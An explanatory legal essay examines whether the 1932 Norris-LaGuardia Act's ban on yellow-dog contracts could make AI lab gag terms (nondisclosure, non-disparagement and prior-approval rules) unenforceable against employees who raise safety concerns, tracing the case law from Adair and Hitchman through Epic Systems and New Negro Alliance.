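# Could the US ban on yellow-dog contracts protect AI lab employees who raise safety concerns?

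## Yellow-dog contracts and the terms that restrict AI lab staff

A yellow-dog contract was a promise, made as a condition of employment, not to join or remain in a labor union. American employers began demanding these promises in writing in the 1870s, and coal companies relied heavily on them in the 1910s and 1920s, with the support of the courts. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 made yellow-dog contracts unenforceable in federal court, so a federal judge cannot order a worker to keep the promise or award the employer damages if the worker breaks it. The Act also tightly limited injunctions, the court orders that employers had used to stop strikes and union organizing.

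AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, ask their staff for promises of a different kind. An employee may have to keep company information secret, refrain from criticizing the company, or clear outside statements with a manager. Here, a "gag term" means any contract term or workplace rule that restricts what a worker may say. The question is whether a labor law from 1932 can help an employee who has signed a gag term and then comes to believe that the lab is about to release a dangerous model.

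The ban on yellow-dog contracts arguably could protect AI lab employees who raise safety concerns together. Besides promises not to join a union, the 1932 Act covers "any other undertaking or promise" contrary to its declared policy, which favors workers who act together for their "mutual aid or protection." If raising a safety concern together counts as such action, the employees' promises to keep quiet might also be unenforceable. But the clause may not extend that far, or the concern may have too little to do with the employees' own working lives. The Act also may not cover the person who speaks. Even if the lab cannot sue over the broken promise, it may still be able to fire the employee.

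The argument from the 1932 Act is a proposal, not settled law. No court appears to have ruled on it, and no published legal analysis seems to apply the Act to an AI lab. The closest is *The Promise of America's Forgotten Labor Law* by Boehm and Ta, trial attorneys at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that decides complaints under the main US labor statute. They expect the Act to regain importance as large companies challenge the board's constitutionality, but they write about strikes and political protest, not AI labs or gag terms. Lawyers who write about lab staff have mostly relied on other law. Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, turns to whistleblower statutes. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a lawyer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks one lab's terms under general contract principles, though the lawyer admits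 to not having seen the contracts.

### How employers used the contracts

Nineteenth-century workers called the yellow-dog contract the "ironclad." Starting with New York in 1887, sixteen states made it a crime to force employees to agree to one. The name "yellow dog" came from the labor press in 1921, when the editor of the mine workers' journal wrote that the agreement reduced any man who signed it to the level of a yellow dog, because he signed away his rights.

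Regional associations of coal operators in West Virginia supplied their members with blank yellow-dog contracts in a long and a short version, according to *Yellow-Dog Contract* (Fauss, 2024). A miner who signed one promised to stay out of the United Mine Workers and every other union, and not to "aid, assist or encourage" them in any way. He could therefore break his contract just by telling a coworker that the union was a good idea, so the yellow-dog contract was already partly a gag term.

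Employers had little use for the contracts against the workers who signed them, since most of these workers had no fixed term of employment and the company could simply dismiss anyone who joined a union. Edwin Witte, who had advised the Senate subcommittee that drafted the bill, described the contracts in *The Federal Anti-Injunction Act* (1932) as practically unenforceable against the workers themselves. Employers instead used them in lawsuits against unions. A company had every worker make the promise and waited for an organizer to arrive. It then sued the organizer and the union's officers, arguing that they were inducing its employees to break their contracts. If the judge granted an injunction, an organizer who kept talking to the miners risked punishment for contempt of court.

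### Three Supreme Court decisions

This worked only if the promise itself was lawful, and legislatures had tried to outlaw it. Congress did so for railroads in the Erdman Act of 1898. Section 10 made it a crime for an interstate railroad to require a yellow-dog promise, or to discriminate against employees, or threaten to fire them, for belonging to a union. In October 1906 William Adair, a master mechanic at the Louisville and Nashville Railroad, fired a locomotive fireman for belonging to a union. A jury found Adair guilty, and the trial court fined him $100.

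In *Adair v. United States* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice John Harlan reasoned that because an employee may quit for any reason, an employer may dismiss for any reason, and that a law upsetting this equality violates the liberty guaranteed by the Fifth Amendment. He also saw no real connection between union membership and interstate commerce, which Congress had claimed to be regulating. Harlan expressly confined the ruling to the part of Section 10 about firing union members. The section's ban on yellow-dog contracts remained law, untested, although writers often say the Court struck it down.

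In 1903, Kansas made it a misdemeanor to require a yellow-dog promise, with a fine of at least $50 or at least thirty days in jail. A case arose in July 1911, when a railway superintendent named Coppage asked a switchman named Hedges to sign a one-sentence agreement to withdraw from the Switchmen's Union while he worked for the company. Hedges, who would have lost $1,500 in insurance benefits by leaving the union, refused to sign, and Coppage dismissed him.

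Kansas convicted Coppage, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three in *Coppage v. State of Kansas* (1915). *Adair* had established that an employer may dismiss a worker for union membership, and Justice Mahlon Pitney reasoned that an employer may therefore take the milder step of asking the worker in advance to promise not to belong to a union. In his view, the worker loses no freedom because he can decline the job, or take it and quit when he wants to join. The Kansas court had argued that workers usually cannot afford to bargain as independently as employers can. Pitney accepted this but thought it did not matter, because some people will have more than others wherever private property exists, and a state may not interfere with contracts merely to reduce that inequality. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that a worker could reasonably believe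 that only a union would get him a fair contract, and that a legislature could act on that belief.

Both majority opinions left room for a law aimed at safety. In *Adair*, the Court accepted that the law may forbid a contract, on reasonable grounds, as harmful to the public interest. In *Coppage*, it faulted the Kansas statute for having no purpose related to public health, safety or morals beyond reducing inequality of wealth. A law against promises to conceal a public danger would have had a safety purpose, so it might have stood a better chance even in 1915, though the Court had no such law before it.

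The promise was lawful, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hitchman Coal & Coke Company v. Mitchell* (1917) showed how an employer could use it. The Hitchman company ran a mine in the northern panhandle of West Virginia with between 200 and 300 men. It accepted the union in April 1903, and the men struck the next day. They struck again in 1904 and 1906. When the last strike collapsed, the company took the miners back at union wages but told each of them that he could not belong to the United Mine Workers and keep his job. This was an oral understanding until January 1908, when the company began having each man sign a card. The card included a promise not to try to get other employees to unionize the mine against the company's wish.

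Thomas Hughes, a union organizer, arrived in September 1907. He held public meetings, spoke to miners one by one, and kept a secret list of those who agreed to join. The company sued the union's officers that October, and a federal judge ordered them to stop. Ten years later, the Supreme Court upheld most of the injunction, again by six to three and again in an opinion by Pitney. He argued that the law protects an employer's good will with its workers from wrongful interference, even if either side can end the employment at any moment, just as it protects a merchant's good will with customers who are free to shop elsewhere. In his view, an outsider who knows the terms of employment and sets out to subvert them acts unlawfully, even without violence.

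The injunction covered even ordinary persuasion. It barred the union men from telling a miner that he was likely to suffer some loss by working at a non-union mine, if their purpose was to unionize the mine without the company's consent. The Court removed the parts of the order against picketing and physical violence, for lack of evidence that the union had threatened either, and much of the remaining order restricted speech.

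Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting with Holmes and Justice John Clarke, read the promise more narrowly. He wrote that the miners had agreed to leave the company if they joined the union, not to stay out of the union. A miner would break the contract only by joining and then staying at the company, and Hughes had merely asked men to agree to join later. Pitney replied that a court of equity looks to substance, and that sixty men who had signed up were effectively members. Brandeis also argued that if a union coerces an employer by threatening to strike, then an employer coerces a worker by refusing to hire anyone who will not sign. He thought neither was coercion in the legal sense, so the union could use its economic pressure as freely as the company had used its own.

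Employers quickly adopted the method. During the 1920s, 231 coal companies in southern West Virginia asked federal courts for injunctions against the union, and all of them got one. State courts issued similar orders to 85 more companies. According to Bastress in *Red Jacket Case*, the federal orders forbade holding meetings, distributing information, urging miners to join, and even paying the court costs of dismissed workers facing eviction from company houses. A federal appeals court upheld the injunctions in 1927, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

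In the 1932 Act, Congress got around *Adair* and *Coppage* by denying employers the help of the federal courts, using its power over what the lower courts may hear. It did not punish employers, as the Erdman Act and the Kansas statute had, for what they did to union members or asked of them. The Senate passed the bill by 75 votes to 5 and the House by 363 to 13. Witte thought this would end the contracts as effectively as criminal penalties, since an employer who could get no injunction had no reason to want the promise. That reasoning fits a contract useful only for suing outsiders, but it applies less easily to a gag term, which a company may want for its effect on the person who signs.

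### The gag terms at AI labs

A nondisclosure agreement is a promise not to reveal information that a company treats as confidential. An engineer who has signed one may not, for example, give a journalist the unpublished results of a model's safety tests. Such agreements also bind workers whom the labs don't employ directly. Many of the people who label training data or moderate content for AI companies work for outside contractors, and when interviewers approached such workers in Kenya, 68 out of 110 refused to talk. Organizers and union leaders blamed nondisclosure agreements, as Tech Policy Press reported in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence*. Labs have ordinary reasons to want these agreements, above all to protect trade secrets. But LawAI warned in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that a broad agreement can defeat a whistleblower statute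 unless the statute makes such agreements unenforceable.

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticize the company, even when the facts are true and public. A former employee who reads about a failed safety test in the newspaper and writes online that the company was reckless has broken the promise without disclosing any secret. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to accept terms that would have indefinitely barred them from criticizing the company, with the loss of their vested equity as the penalty (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

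A prior-approval rule requires staff to get permission before they speak or publish outside the company. For example, a lab's handbook might require researchers to send every conference talk, interview and blog post to the communications department first. The rule doesn't forbid any particular opinion, and the department may approve nearly everything, but it delays staff who want to raise a safety concern publicly and lets management learn who is worried, and about what, before anyone outside does.

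One remark can fall under all of these terms. If an engineer tells a reporter that the lab cut short its testing of a new model and was wrong to do so, disclosing the shortened testing may breach the nondisclosure agreement, criticizing it may breach the non-disparagement clause, and speaking to the reporter without approval breaches the prior-approval rule. An employee released from one term may still be bound by another.

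### What counts as a safety concern

"Safety concern" is a loose phrase, and the law treats different concerns very differently.

Some safety concerns are about danger to staff. A worker who labels violent images all day without psychological support may have such a concern, as may a researcher whose lab handles hazardous biological material carelessly.

Others are about danger to the public. The familiar examples are extreme, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Gantt gives the more everyday example of models that draw users into emotional attachments and contribute to psychotic episodes.

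Employees may also raise concerns that the company has broken its own commitments. If a lab has announced that it will let outside experts test each model before release, and managers skip this testing to meet a launch date, an employee can object even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Then there is a breach of law, as when a lab conceals an incident that a statute obliges it to report.

A single event can fall under several of these headings. A lab that skips promised tests and releases a model that can provide dangerous biological information has broken a commitment and endangered the public, but whether it has also broken the law depends on which statutes are in force. That may determine whether an employee who reports the lab is protected, because existing whistleblower protections generally cover only reports of lawbreaking, according to Gantt. LawAI identified the same gap in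 California's general whistleblower statute, which does not protect an employee who discloses a serious public danger that breaks no law.

Labor law applies a different test to the same concerns, roughly whether employees are acting together to improve their situation as employees. Concerns about danger to staff fit that description well. The fit is poor, or at least not obvious, for danger to the public, such as the serious risks from AI systems that led current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to call for a "right to warn" in June 2024.

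## What the 1932 Act makes unenforceable

Congress put the ban on yellow-dog contracts in Section 3 of the *Norris-LaGuardia Act* (1932). The section is still in force, with its wording unchanged, in Title 29 of the U.S. Code. Whether it can help an AI lab employee depends on a few words that Congress wrote with union organizing in mind.

### The promises in Section 3

Section 3 makes two promises unenforceable: not to join or remain in a labor organization, and to quit the job on joining one. *Hitchman* involved a dispute over which of these the miners had made. Section 3 covers both, so the difference no longer matters, and an employer can't avoid the Act by rewording one promise as the other. The Act applies whether the promise is written or oral, express or implied.

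A gag term is neither of these promises, because an engineer who has signed a nondisclosure agreement and a non-disparagement clause may still join a union and keep her job. Section 3 could help her only through its catch-all clause, which covers "any other undertaking or promise in conflict with the public policy" that Congress declared in Section 2.

Congress declared all these promises contrary to the public policy of the United States. It also barred any "court of the United States" from enforcing them or granting "legal or equitable relief" based on them. Legal relief mostly means money damages, and equitable relief mostly means injunctions.

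The ban on relief isn't limited to lawsuits against the person who made the promise, so employers could no longer use workers' promises against organizers in federal court, as the employer did in *Hitchman*. Section 4 also bars federal courts, in a labor dispute, from enjoining anyone from urging workers to join a union without fraud or violence, whatever the workers have promised. If a gag term fell under Section 3, a lab could not use it in federal court against an advocacy group that had persuaded an engineer to speak.

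### The policy in Section 2

Congress explained in Section 2 that it was acting because of unequal bargaining power, which Pitney had thought irrelevant in *Coppage*. It found that government had helped property owners combine in corporations, while the individual worker without an organization was "commonly helpless to exercise actual liberty of contract." It said that workers should be free not to associate with their fellow workers, but that they also needed full freedom to do so and to choose representatives to negotiate their terms of employment.

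The end of the section matters most for gag terms. Workers are to be free from employers' interference, restraint or coercion when they choose representatives, organize, or engage in "other concerted activities" for collective bargaining or "other mutual aid or protection." Concerted activity is, roughly, action that employees take together, or that one employee takes on behalf of others or to start group action. Congress used the same words three years later in the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (the NLRA), now the main US labor statute, so court decisions about the NLRA are the best available guide to their meaning in the 1932 Act.

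### Whether the catch-all clause covers gag terms

The argument that the Act covers more than yellow-dog contracts starts from the words "any other." Besides two promises about union membership, the Act makes unenforceable any other promise that conflicts with Section 2. That clause would have no effect if the Act applied only to the listed contracts, as some employers' lawyers have argued.

Workers also cannot act together without talking. Suppose five researchers at a lab handle hazardous biological samples, and each privately thinks the protective equipment is inadequate. They can't petition management together until one of them raises the matter with the others. A promise never to discuss hazards with coworkers would therefore prevent the petition, just as a promise not to sign it would.

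This reading also has historical support. *The Meaning and Contemporary Vitality of the Norris-LaGuardia Act* (Finkin, 2014) reports that the name "yellow-dog contract" covered not only promises about unions but also contracts prohibiting "all manner of concerted activities apart from union membership or support." Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg quoted this passage in her dissent in *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), a U.S. Supreme Court case about arbitration. She also quoted Senator George Norris, the Act's sponsor, who had complained that a worker under such a contract must "singly present any grievance he has."

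Speaking to outsiders can be part of acting together. Section 4 of the 1932 Act bars federal courts from enjoining people who publicize the facts of a labor dispute by speaking, advertising or any other method that doesn't involve fraud or violence, so Congress evidently expected workers to take their case to the public. Ginsburg listed decisions from the 1940s and 1950s in which the labor board and the courts, applying the same words about acting together in the NLRA, protected employees' joint appeals to the media, legislatures and government agencies.

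The opposing argument starts from the two promises the Act lists, both of which concern belonging to an organization. Judges often interpret general words in light of the specific examples beside them, and a promise to keep test results confidential is not much like a promise to stay out of a union. An engineer who promises confidentiality can still organize, elect representatives and bargain with the lab, including over safety.

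The Act's declared policy supports the same reading. Congress was worried that a worker on her own could not obtain "acceptable terms and conditions of employment." An engineer who tells a newspaper that a model could help someone build a biological weapon wants to protect the public, and may be content with her own pay, hours and working conditions. She may also be acting alone, in which case her warning is not concerted activity.

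A very broad reading of the catch-all clause would also put ordinary trade-secret agreements in doubt, because almost any secrecy promise limits what coworkers can say together in public. Companies were already using such promises to protect their inventions and methods in 1932, so Congress would probably have mentioned them if it had intended that result.

The wording of Section 3 weakens the objection based on its list of examples. Judges usually narrow general words that come at the end of a list, but Section 3 puts the general words first and introduces the examples with "including specifically." It also tells courts to measure other promises against the public policy declared in Section 2. The narrowing rule applies more strongly to Section 2 itself, where "other concerted activities" comes after choosing representatives and self-organization.

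The objection based on the Act's declared policy is harder to answer. A judge could accept that the catch-all clause extends beyond union membership and still hold that a gag term is unenforceable only to the extent that it stops employees from acting together over their own working lives. This seems the most defensible reading, and it would protect the five researchers who want better equipment but not the engineer who goes alone to a newspaper about a danger to the public.

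### How the argument fared in the arbitration cases

The labor board and the U.S. Supreme Court have considered the catch-all clause in disputes over a different contract term. Many employers require staff to take any legal claim to a private arbitrator individually and to give up the right to sue as a group. Like a gag term, this requirement leaves workers free to join a union but takes away one way of acting together.

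In January 2006, D. R. Horton, a home builder operating in more than twenty states, began requiring all its employees to sign such an agreement. Michael Cuda, a superintendent, had to sign it to keep his job. In 2008 his lawyer tried to start arbitration for Cuda and other superintendents across the country, claiming that the company had wrongly classified them as exempt from federal wage and hour law. The company replied that the agreement barred collective claims.

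The labor board sided with Cuda in *D. R. Horton, Inc. and Michael Cuda* (2012). It relied mainly on the NLRA but also read the 1932 Act as barring federal courts from enforcing "a broad array of 'yellow dog'-like contracts." The board reasoned that a joint lawsuit over pay is a controversy about terms of employment and therefore a labor dispute. The Act protects people who lawfully help someone pursue a lawsuit in such a dispute. The board concluded that a promise never to take part in a joint lawsuit conflicts with the policy in Section 2 and falls under the catch-all clause.

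The board also cited its 1992 decision in *Barrow Utilities & Electric*, which had counted a promise to report on other people's union activities as a kind of yellow-dog contract. Someone who has made that promise can still join the union herself, so the decision shows that the board was not concerned only with membership. This makes it a useful precedent for lab staff.

This seems to be the closest any official body has come to accepting the broad reading. But in December 2013, according to the labor board's docket, a federal appeals court enforced only part of the order. The court rejected the ruling on joint claims.

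Finkin, a law professor, took up the question the following year. His article opens with Tiffany Ryan, who joined JPMorgan Chase in 2010 and had to sign a six-page agreement to arbitrate her legal claims. One clause waived her right to join a class or collective action. Finkin thought the arbitration requirement was easy to explain, since employers see arbitration as confidential and expect it to be cheap and quick. The waiver puzzled him more, because handling many small claims together is usually considered more efficient than one by one.

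Finkin presented the dispute as one involving two very different statutes. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 came from a committee of commercial lawyers and passed with little controversy after its drafters added an exemption for employment to meet the unions' objections. The 1932 Act came out of decades of conflict over whether employers had to deal with their workers collectively. Finkin later filed a brief in *Epic Systems* for the National Academy of Arbitrators, according to the University of Illinois.

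The Supreme Court decided *Epic Systems* in May 2018 by five votes to four. In one of the three cases, Stephen Morris, a junior accountant at Ernst & Young, had sued for overtime pay on behalf of a nationwide class, although he had agreed to individual arbitration. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that the Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce such agreements as written, unless Congress clearly intended another statute to override that requirement.

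Gorsuch found no such intention in the NLRA. The words "other concerted activities" end a list about forming unions and bargaining, so he read them to cover similar things that employees "just do" for themselves when they associate at work. He thought class actions, with their elaborate court procedures, were too different. He added that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes," meaning that it doesn't make large changes to the law through vague or minor provisions.

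Gorsuch dealt with the 1932 Act in a single paragraph, concluding that it "adds nothing here." In his view, its policy is the same as the NLRA's, so it does not conflict with the Arbitration Act either. He also cited *Boys Markets* (1970), where the Court held that the 1932 Act's limits on injunctions do not prevent courts from enforcing arbitration agreements. He denied that the Court was reviving the yellow-dog contract, and wrote that workers' rights to unionize and bargain were as strong as before.

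Ginsburg, joined by three other justices, would have held the waivers unenforceable under both statutes. She argued that Congress had meant in 1932 to defeat contracts against concerted activity "of any and every kind." In her view, an employer that makes its staff give up joint claims interferes with concerted activity, so Section 3 forbids federal courts to enforce the waiver. She thought *Boys Markets* irrelevant because a union had negotiated the agreement in that case, whereas these employers had imposed their terms on individuals. She also pointed out that Section 15 of the 1932 Act repealed all conflicting laws, which would include the Arbitration Act of 1925 where the two conflict. Gorsuch did not respond to this point.

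*Epic Systems* weakens the argument about gag terms less than its phrase "adds nothing here" might suggest. The majority held that the 1932 Act does not override a federal statute requiring courts to enforce arbitration agreements, and no similar statute requires them to enforce non-disparagement clauses. The majority did not hold that the catch-all clause is limited to union membership. Telling a coworker about a hazard is also a much better example of something employees "just do" than bringing a class action.

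But a judge who follows Gorsuch in reading "other concerted activities" alongside unions and bargaining may find that a public warning about a dangerous model has little to do with either. If the 1932 Act and the NLRA have the same policy, it is hard to argue that the 1932 Act protects speech that the NLRA does not. An employee whose raising of a safety concern is not for "mutual aid or protection" under the NLRA would probably also lose under Section 3.

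### A lawsuit in federal court

Suppose a San Francisco lab shortens testing of a new model and has its evaluation team work through several nights to finish. Six team members write an open letter saying that exhausted people are approving safety tests. They ask the lab to postpone the release and hire more testers. One of the six, an engineer who lives and works in Oregon, gives the letter to a newspaper. The lab sues her for breaking her non-disparagement clause, seeking $200,000 in damages and an injunction against further criticism.

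A claim for breach of contract normally arises under state law. A federal court can hear this one because the engineer and the lab are citizens of different states and the lab is asking for more than $75,000.

The engineer pleads Section 3, so she has to persuade the judge that enforcing her promise would conflict with the policy in Section 2. The facts help her, because six employees wrote the letter together and it concerns their own hours and workload. The lab would probably answer that the letter is really about when to release a product, which is a decision for management.

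If the judge accepts the defense, the lab gets neither the damages nor the injunction, since both depend on the promise. The rest of the contract might well remain enforceable. The judge could refuse to enforce the clause against this letter and still enforce it against a later post mocking the lab's products. The Act has no express rule for a promise that conflicts with its policy only in some cases.

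Section 3 would also do little against claims that don't rest on a promise. For instance, if the letter had reproduced the lab's unpublished test methods, the lab could add a trade-secret claim, and the engineer would need a different defense against that claim.

Even if the judge found the clause enforceable, the lab might not get its injunction. In a case growing out of a labor dispute, the Act requires the judge to hear witnesses in open court and to find, among other things, that the employer faces substantial and irreparable injury and that damages would not be adequate. The judge may not enjoin peaceful publicity about the dispute. These rules apply only to injunctions, so the engineer would still face the claim for damages. They also help her only if an argument about testing and staffing counts as a labor dispute.

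Instead of suing, a lab may prefer to cancel an employee's equity, as OpenAI's exit terms once threatened, and leave her to bring the lawsuit. If the lab then argues in its defense that she broke her promise to stay silent, she can reply that accepting this defense would enforce the promise. The Act's words "shall not be enforceable" support her reply. Its ban on "granting" relief helps her less, because the lab is only asking the court to refuse her relief. No court appears to have settled the point for a gag term.

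### State courts and arbitration

Many lawsuits over gag terms would never reach a federal judge. If the engineer lived in California, she and the lab would be citizens of the same state, so an ordinary contract claim against her would belong in state court. She couldn't move the case to federal court by pleading Section 3, because a federal defense alone doesn't give a defendant that right.

An employee in state court loses the most useful part of Section 3, its bar on enforcement, because that bar applies only in a "court of the United States." Congress defined this as a court whose jurisdiction an Act of Congress confers, defines or limits, including the courts of the District of Columbia. State courts get their jurisdiction from state law. The employee can still point out that Congress declared these promises contrary to the public policy of the United States, a statement not confined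 to federal courts, and ask the state judge to refuse enforcement on that ground. But the decision would depend on the judge's view of policy, because Section 3 would not oblige the judge to agree.

Arbitration is worse for the engineer. An arbitrator isn't a court, and after *Epic Systems* a judge will usually send the dispute to arbitration if the contract provides for it. The six people who wrote the letter might each have to defend themselves separately. If one of them won, the ruling would probably stay confidential and would not bind the next arbitrator. If the engineer lost and refused to pay, the lab might ask a federal court to confirm the award, and she could then argue that the court would be granting relief on a forbidden promise. But courts review arbitrators' decisions very narrowly, so she would be unwise to count on that argument.

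California has its own law on yellow-dog contracts in Sections 920 to 923 of its Labor Code. State courts may not enforce a promise not to join a union, and an employer who compels a worker to make one commits a misdemeanor. The federal Act has no such penalty. However, the promises that the California law makes unenforceable concern union membership, and the law appears to have no catch-all clause. An engineer who has signed a gag term would have to rely on Section 923, which declares a state policy in nearly the same words as Section 2 of the federal Act, including "mutual aid or protection."

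California judges have read that policy more broadly than its words suggest. In *Gelini v. Tishgart* (1999), a California Court of Appeal case, an employer fired a worker over a letter after she chose an attorney to represent her. A jury awarded her $15,000, according to FindLaw's *Labor & Employment Update* (2000). The employer argued on appeal that Section 923 protects only collective bargaining and employees who organize themselves, not an individual who hires a lawyer.

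The judges more or less agreed with him, writing that they would have ruled against the worker if the question had been new, since Section 923 seemed to be about collective bargaining and "other mutual remedies." But another panel had already held in *Montalvo v. Zamora* (1970) that a single employee may choose an attorney to negotiate the terms of employment, and that an employer may not fire her for it. The California Supreme Court had since mentioned that ruling with approval, so the California Court of Appeal followed it and let the verdict stand. *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the law firm Seyfarth's guide for employers, still cites both cases.

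An engineer in California who hires a lawyer to negotiate over her workload or her exposure to hazardous samples could therefore have some protection, even if no coworker joins her. The federal policy doesn't clearly protect her in that situation. But both cases concerned a worker's choice of representative and the employer's decision to fire her. Neither involved enforcing a promise of silence, and judges who followed *Montalvo* reluctantly seem unlikely to extend it to a lone employee who speaks to the press.

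### From an unenforceable promise to a forbidden practice

Under the 1932 Act, an employer could still ask for yellow-dog promises, and a worker who didn't know they were unenforceable might keep them anyway. The same is true of a gag term today, because a legal defense doesn't help an engineer who stays silent for fear of a lawsuit, even if that defense would have succeeded in court.

The NLRA changed this in 1935. It barred employers from interfering with, restraining or coercing employees in their concerted activities, and made doing so an "unfair labor practice," which the labor board can act on. An employer could now break the law by obtaining the promise, even if it never tried to enforce it.

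The U.S. Supreme Court explained how this works in *National Licorice Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1940). The company made licorice in Brooklyn with about 140 production workers, and by late July 1937 some 109 of them had applied to join a union. The company refused to recognize the union as the representative of the whole workforce, and the workers went on strike in August. When the plant reopened, the company dealt instead with an employee committee that it had helped set up and controlled. Through the committee, it offered each worker an individual contract with a 5 percent raise, overtime pay and a week's vacation. According to several witnesses, the company's president said he would not protect the jobs of those who refused to sign.

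The committee and 118 employees signed. In return for the raise, they gave up the right to strike and the right to demand a signed agreement with any union. A worker who lost his job could tell the company why the dismissal was unfair, but the question could not go to arbitration or mediation. The Court thought this would discourage workers from presenting such a grievance through a union or anyone else, and perhaps forbid them from doing so.

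None of the contract terms the Court described prohibited joining a union. But the summary of the labor board's own decision, *National Licorice Co* (1938), labels the contracts "yellow dog." The board was already using the name for promises that did not prohibit union membership but kept members from acting together.

The company objected that the board could not rule on the contracts without bringing in the workers who had signed them. Justice Harlan Stone, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, rejected this argument because the board was enforcing a public right against the employer, not settling a private dispute about the contracts. An employer could not escape the NLRA by getting its workers to sign away their rights. The board could therefore order the company to stop using the contracts and to post a notice telling employees that the contracts violated the law. The Court made the board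 remove the words "void and of no effect" from the notice, because workers might have rights under the contracts, such as the raise. Four years later, in *J. I. Case*, the Court restated the rule that an individual contract obtained through an unfair labor practice may not benefit the employer or disadvantage employees.

The labor board applied this to agreements that came with a financial reward. In a 1939 case against Vincennes Steel, which the board cited in *D. R. Horton*, employees could buy company stock only if they agreed not to seek wage increases. The board found the plan unlawful, and a federal appeals court upheld that finding. A lab that makes an employee's equity depend on her silence offers a similar inducement, but she would still have to show that the silence restricts concerted activity.

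Unlike under the 1932 Act, a lab employee can file a charge with the labor board while she still works at the lab, before she has said anything in public or been sued. If the board finds the gag term unlawful, it can order the lab to stop using it for the whole workforce. She may also be better off in court, because she can argue that the promise is illegal and not merely contrary to policy. Ginsburg quoted the rule from *Kaiser Steel* (1982): "illegal promises will not be enforced in cases controlled by the federal law."

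## What the Supreme Court decided in 1938, and the rules on employer property

Most of the 1932 Act's limits on injunctions apply only to cases that grow out of a labor dispute. To rely on those limits, the engineer who gave her team's letter to a newspaper would have to show that she was in a labor dispute. Section 3 has no such condition. The leading decision on what counts as a labor dispute came from a protest over hiring at a grocery store, and people often misdescribe it.

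### One picket on Eleventh Street

On April 3, 1936, the Sanitary Grocery Company, which ran 255 stores in Washington, D.C., opened a new one on Eleventh Street. The New Negro Alliance, a Black civic association, asked the company to hire Black clerks in certain stores as positions opened. The company ignored the request. On April 4 the Alliance had one person patrol in front of the new store with a placard that read "Buy Where You Can Work!" and "No Negroes Employed Here!" It also picketed two other stores, or announced that it would. Neither the Alliance nor its officers worked for the company or in the grocery trade.

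The company sued in federal court, claiming that the pickets had jostled customers, obstructed the entrance and attracted disorderly crowds. It attached four photographs, one of which shows a man wearing a placard on the sidewalk and nobody else. The Alliance denied any disorder. The courts decided the case on the written pleadings, without hearing witnesses, so in *New Negro Alliance v. Sanitary Grocery Co.* (1938) the Supreme Court assumed that the picket was orderly and the placard true.

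The trial judge had ordered the Alliance to stop picketing and to stop urging people to boycott the company. He saw no labor dispute, and neither did the appeals court, because the Alliance was not asking for anything to do with wages, hours, unions or better working conditions. Justice Owen Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, thought this reading too narrow. Under Section 13 a labor dispute includes "any controversy concerning terms or conditions of employment," and the two sides need not be employer and employee. A dispute over whether a company will hire Black clerks fits that definition, and an association that wants it to hire them has an interest in the outcome. Roberts added that people might reasonably consider race discrimination by an employer more unfair than discrimination against union members.

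Since this was a labor dispute, Sections 4 and 7 restricted what the trial judge could do. Section 4 lists conduct that a federal judge may not enjoin. Besides publicity about the dispute, which can take the form of patrolling, the list includes meeting peaceably to promote one's side and agreeing with other people to do so. Section 7 applies to any injunction in a labor dispute. In addition to finding irreparable injury and no adequate remedy in damages, the judge must find that:

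- someone has committed or threatened unlawful acts;
- refusing the order would hurt the employer more than granting it would hurt the defendant;
- the police are unable or unwilling to protect the employer's property.

The trial judge had not complied with the Act, so the Court reversed the injunction.

Justice James McReynolds, joined by Justice Pierce Butler, objected that a company would now face a labor dispute whenever strangers disliked its choice of employees and it failed to respond. His account of the ruling is hostile but not very unfair, and it shows why the case could help outsiders who want to campaign against an AI lab.

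### What the case did not decide

*New Negro Alliance* did not decide whether people may spread information on an employer's private property, though summaries often claim that it protects them. The picketer walked in front of the store, and Roberts did not discuss whether the picketer could have gone inside or stood on the company's land. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New Negro Alliance v. Sanitary Grocery Co., Inc* reproduces a photograph from the same month of Belford Lawson, who founded the Alliance and helped represent it before the Supreme Court, picketing at the corner of Eleventh and U Streets.

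If anything, the opinion suggests that trespass isn't protected. Roberts wrote that Congress meant to protect peaceful publicity "short of fraud, breach of the peace, violence, or conduct otherwise unlawful," and trespass could well count as unlawful conduct.

The case also did not involve yellow-dog contracts. Nobody at the Alliance had promised the company anything, so the Court had no reason to interpret Section 3 or its catch-all clause. Congress did not amend the Act in 1938. The Court amended its own opinion by an order of April 25, but in 1942 it still quoted Section 13 as Congress had enacted it in 1932.

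### Campaigns about jobs and campaigns about products

Suppose members of an advocacy group picket peacefully on the public sidewalk outside a lab, with signs saying that its staff have signed non-disparagement clauses. They demand that the lab remove the clauses from its employment contracts. None of them works there, and their real aim may be to slow down AI development. Under the 1938 decision, a federal judge still could not forbid the picketing, because the group wants the lab to change its terms of employment. Employees of a rival lab who joined in would have an even stronger case, because Section 13 expressly includes people in the same industry.

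The signs would have to be honest, because Section 4 does not protect fraud. The grocery company complained that the Alliance was telling the public that the company had no Black employees, when it had some. But the placard was about one store, and the Court accepted that it was true. A group outside a lab would be wise to be just as exact about which employees had signed what. An honest mistake is probably not fraud, but a judge who suspected a deliberate falsehood could be less sympathetic to the group.

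If the same group demanded that the lab cancel the release of a model, it would probably lose the Act's protection, because the dispute would no longer be about anyone's employment. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Columbia River Packers Association, Inc. v. Hinton* (1942). A fishermen's union on the Pacific coast demanded that a canning company buy fish only from its members. The company refused, the members stopped selling to it, and the company sued under antitrust law. An appeals court held that this was a labor dispute and that the trial judge therefore had no power to issue an injunction.

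Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Supreme Court, disagreed. The fishermen owned or leased their own boats, worth $100 to $15,000, and wanted to remain independent businessmen. Black accepted that the parties to a labor dispute need not be employer and employee, but he held that the employment relationship must be "the matrix of the controversy," as he thought it had been in *New Negro Alliance*. Some of the fishermen had a few employees, who also belonged to the union, but this made no difference because the dispute was not about those employees' wages or hours.

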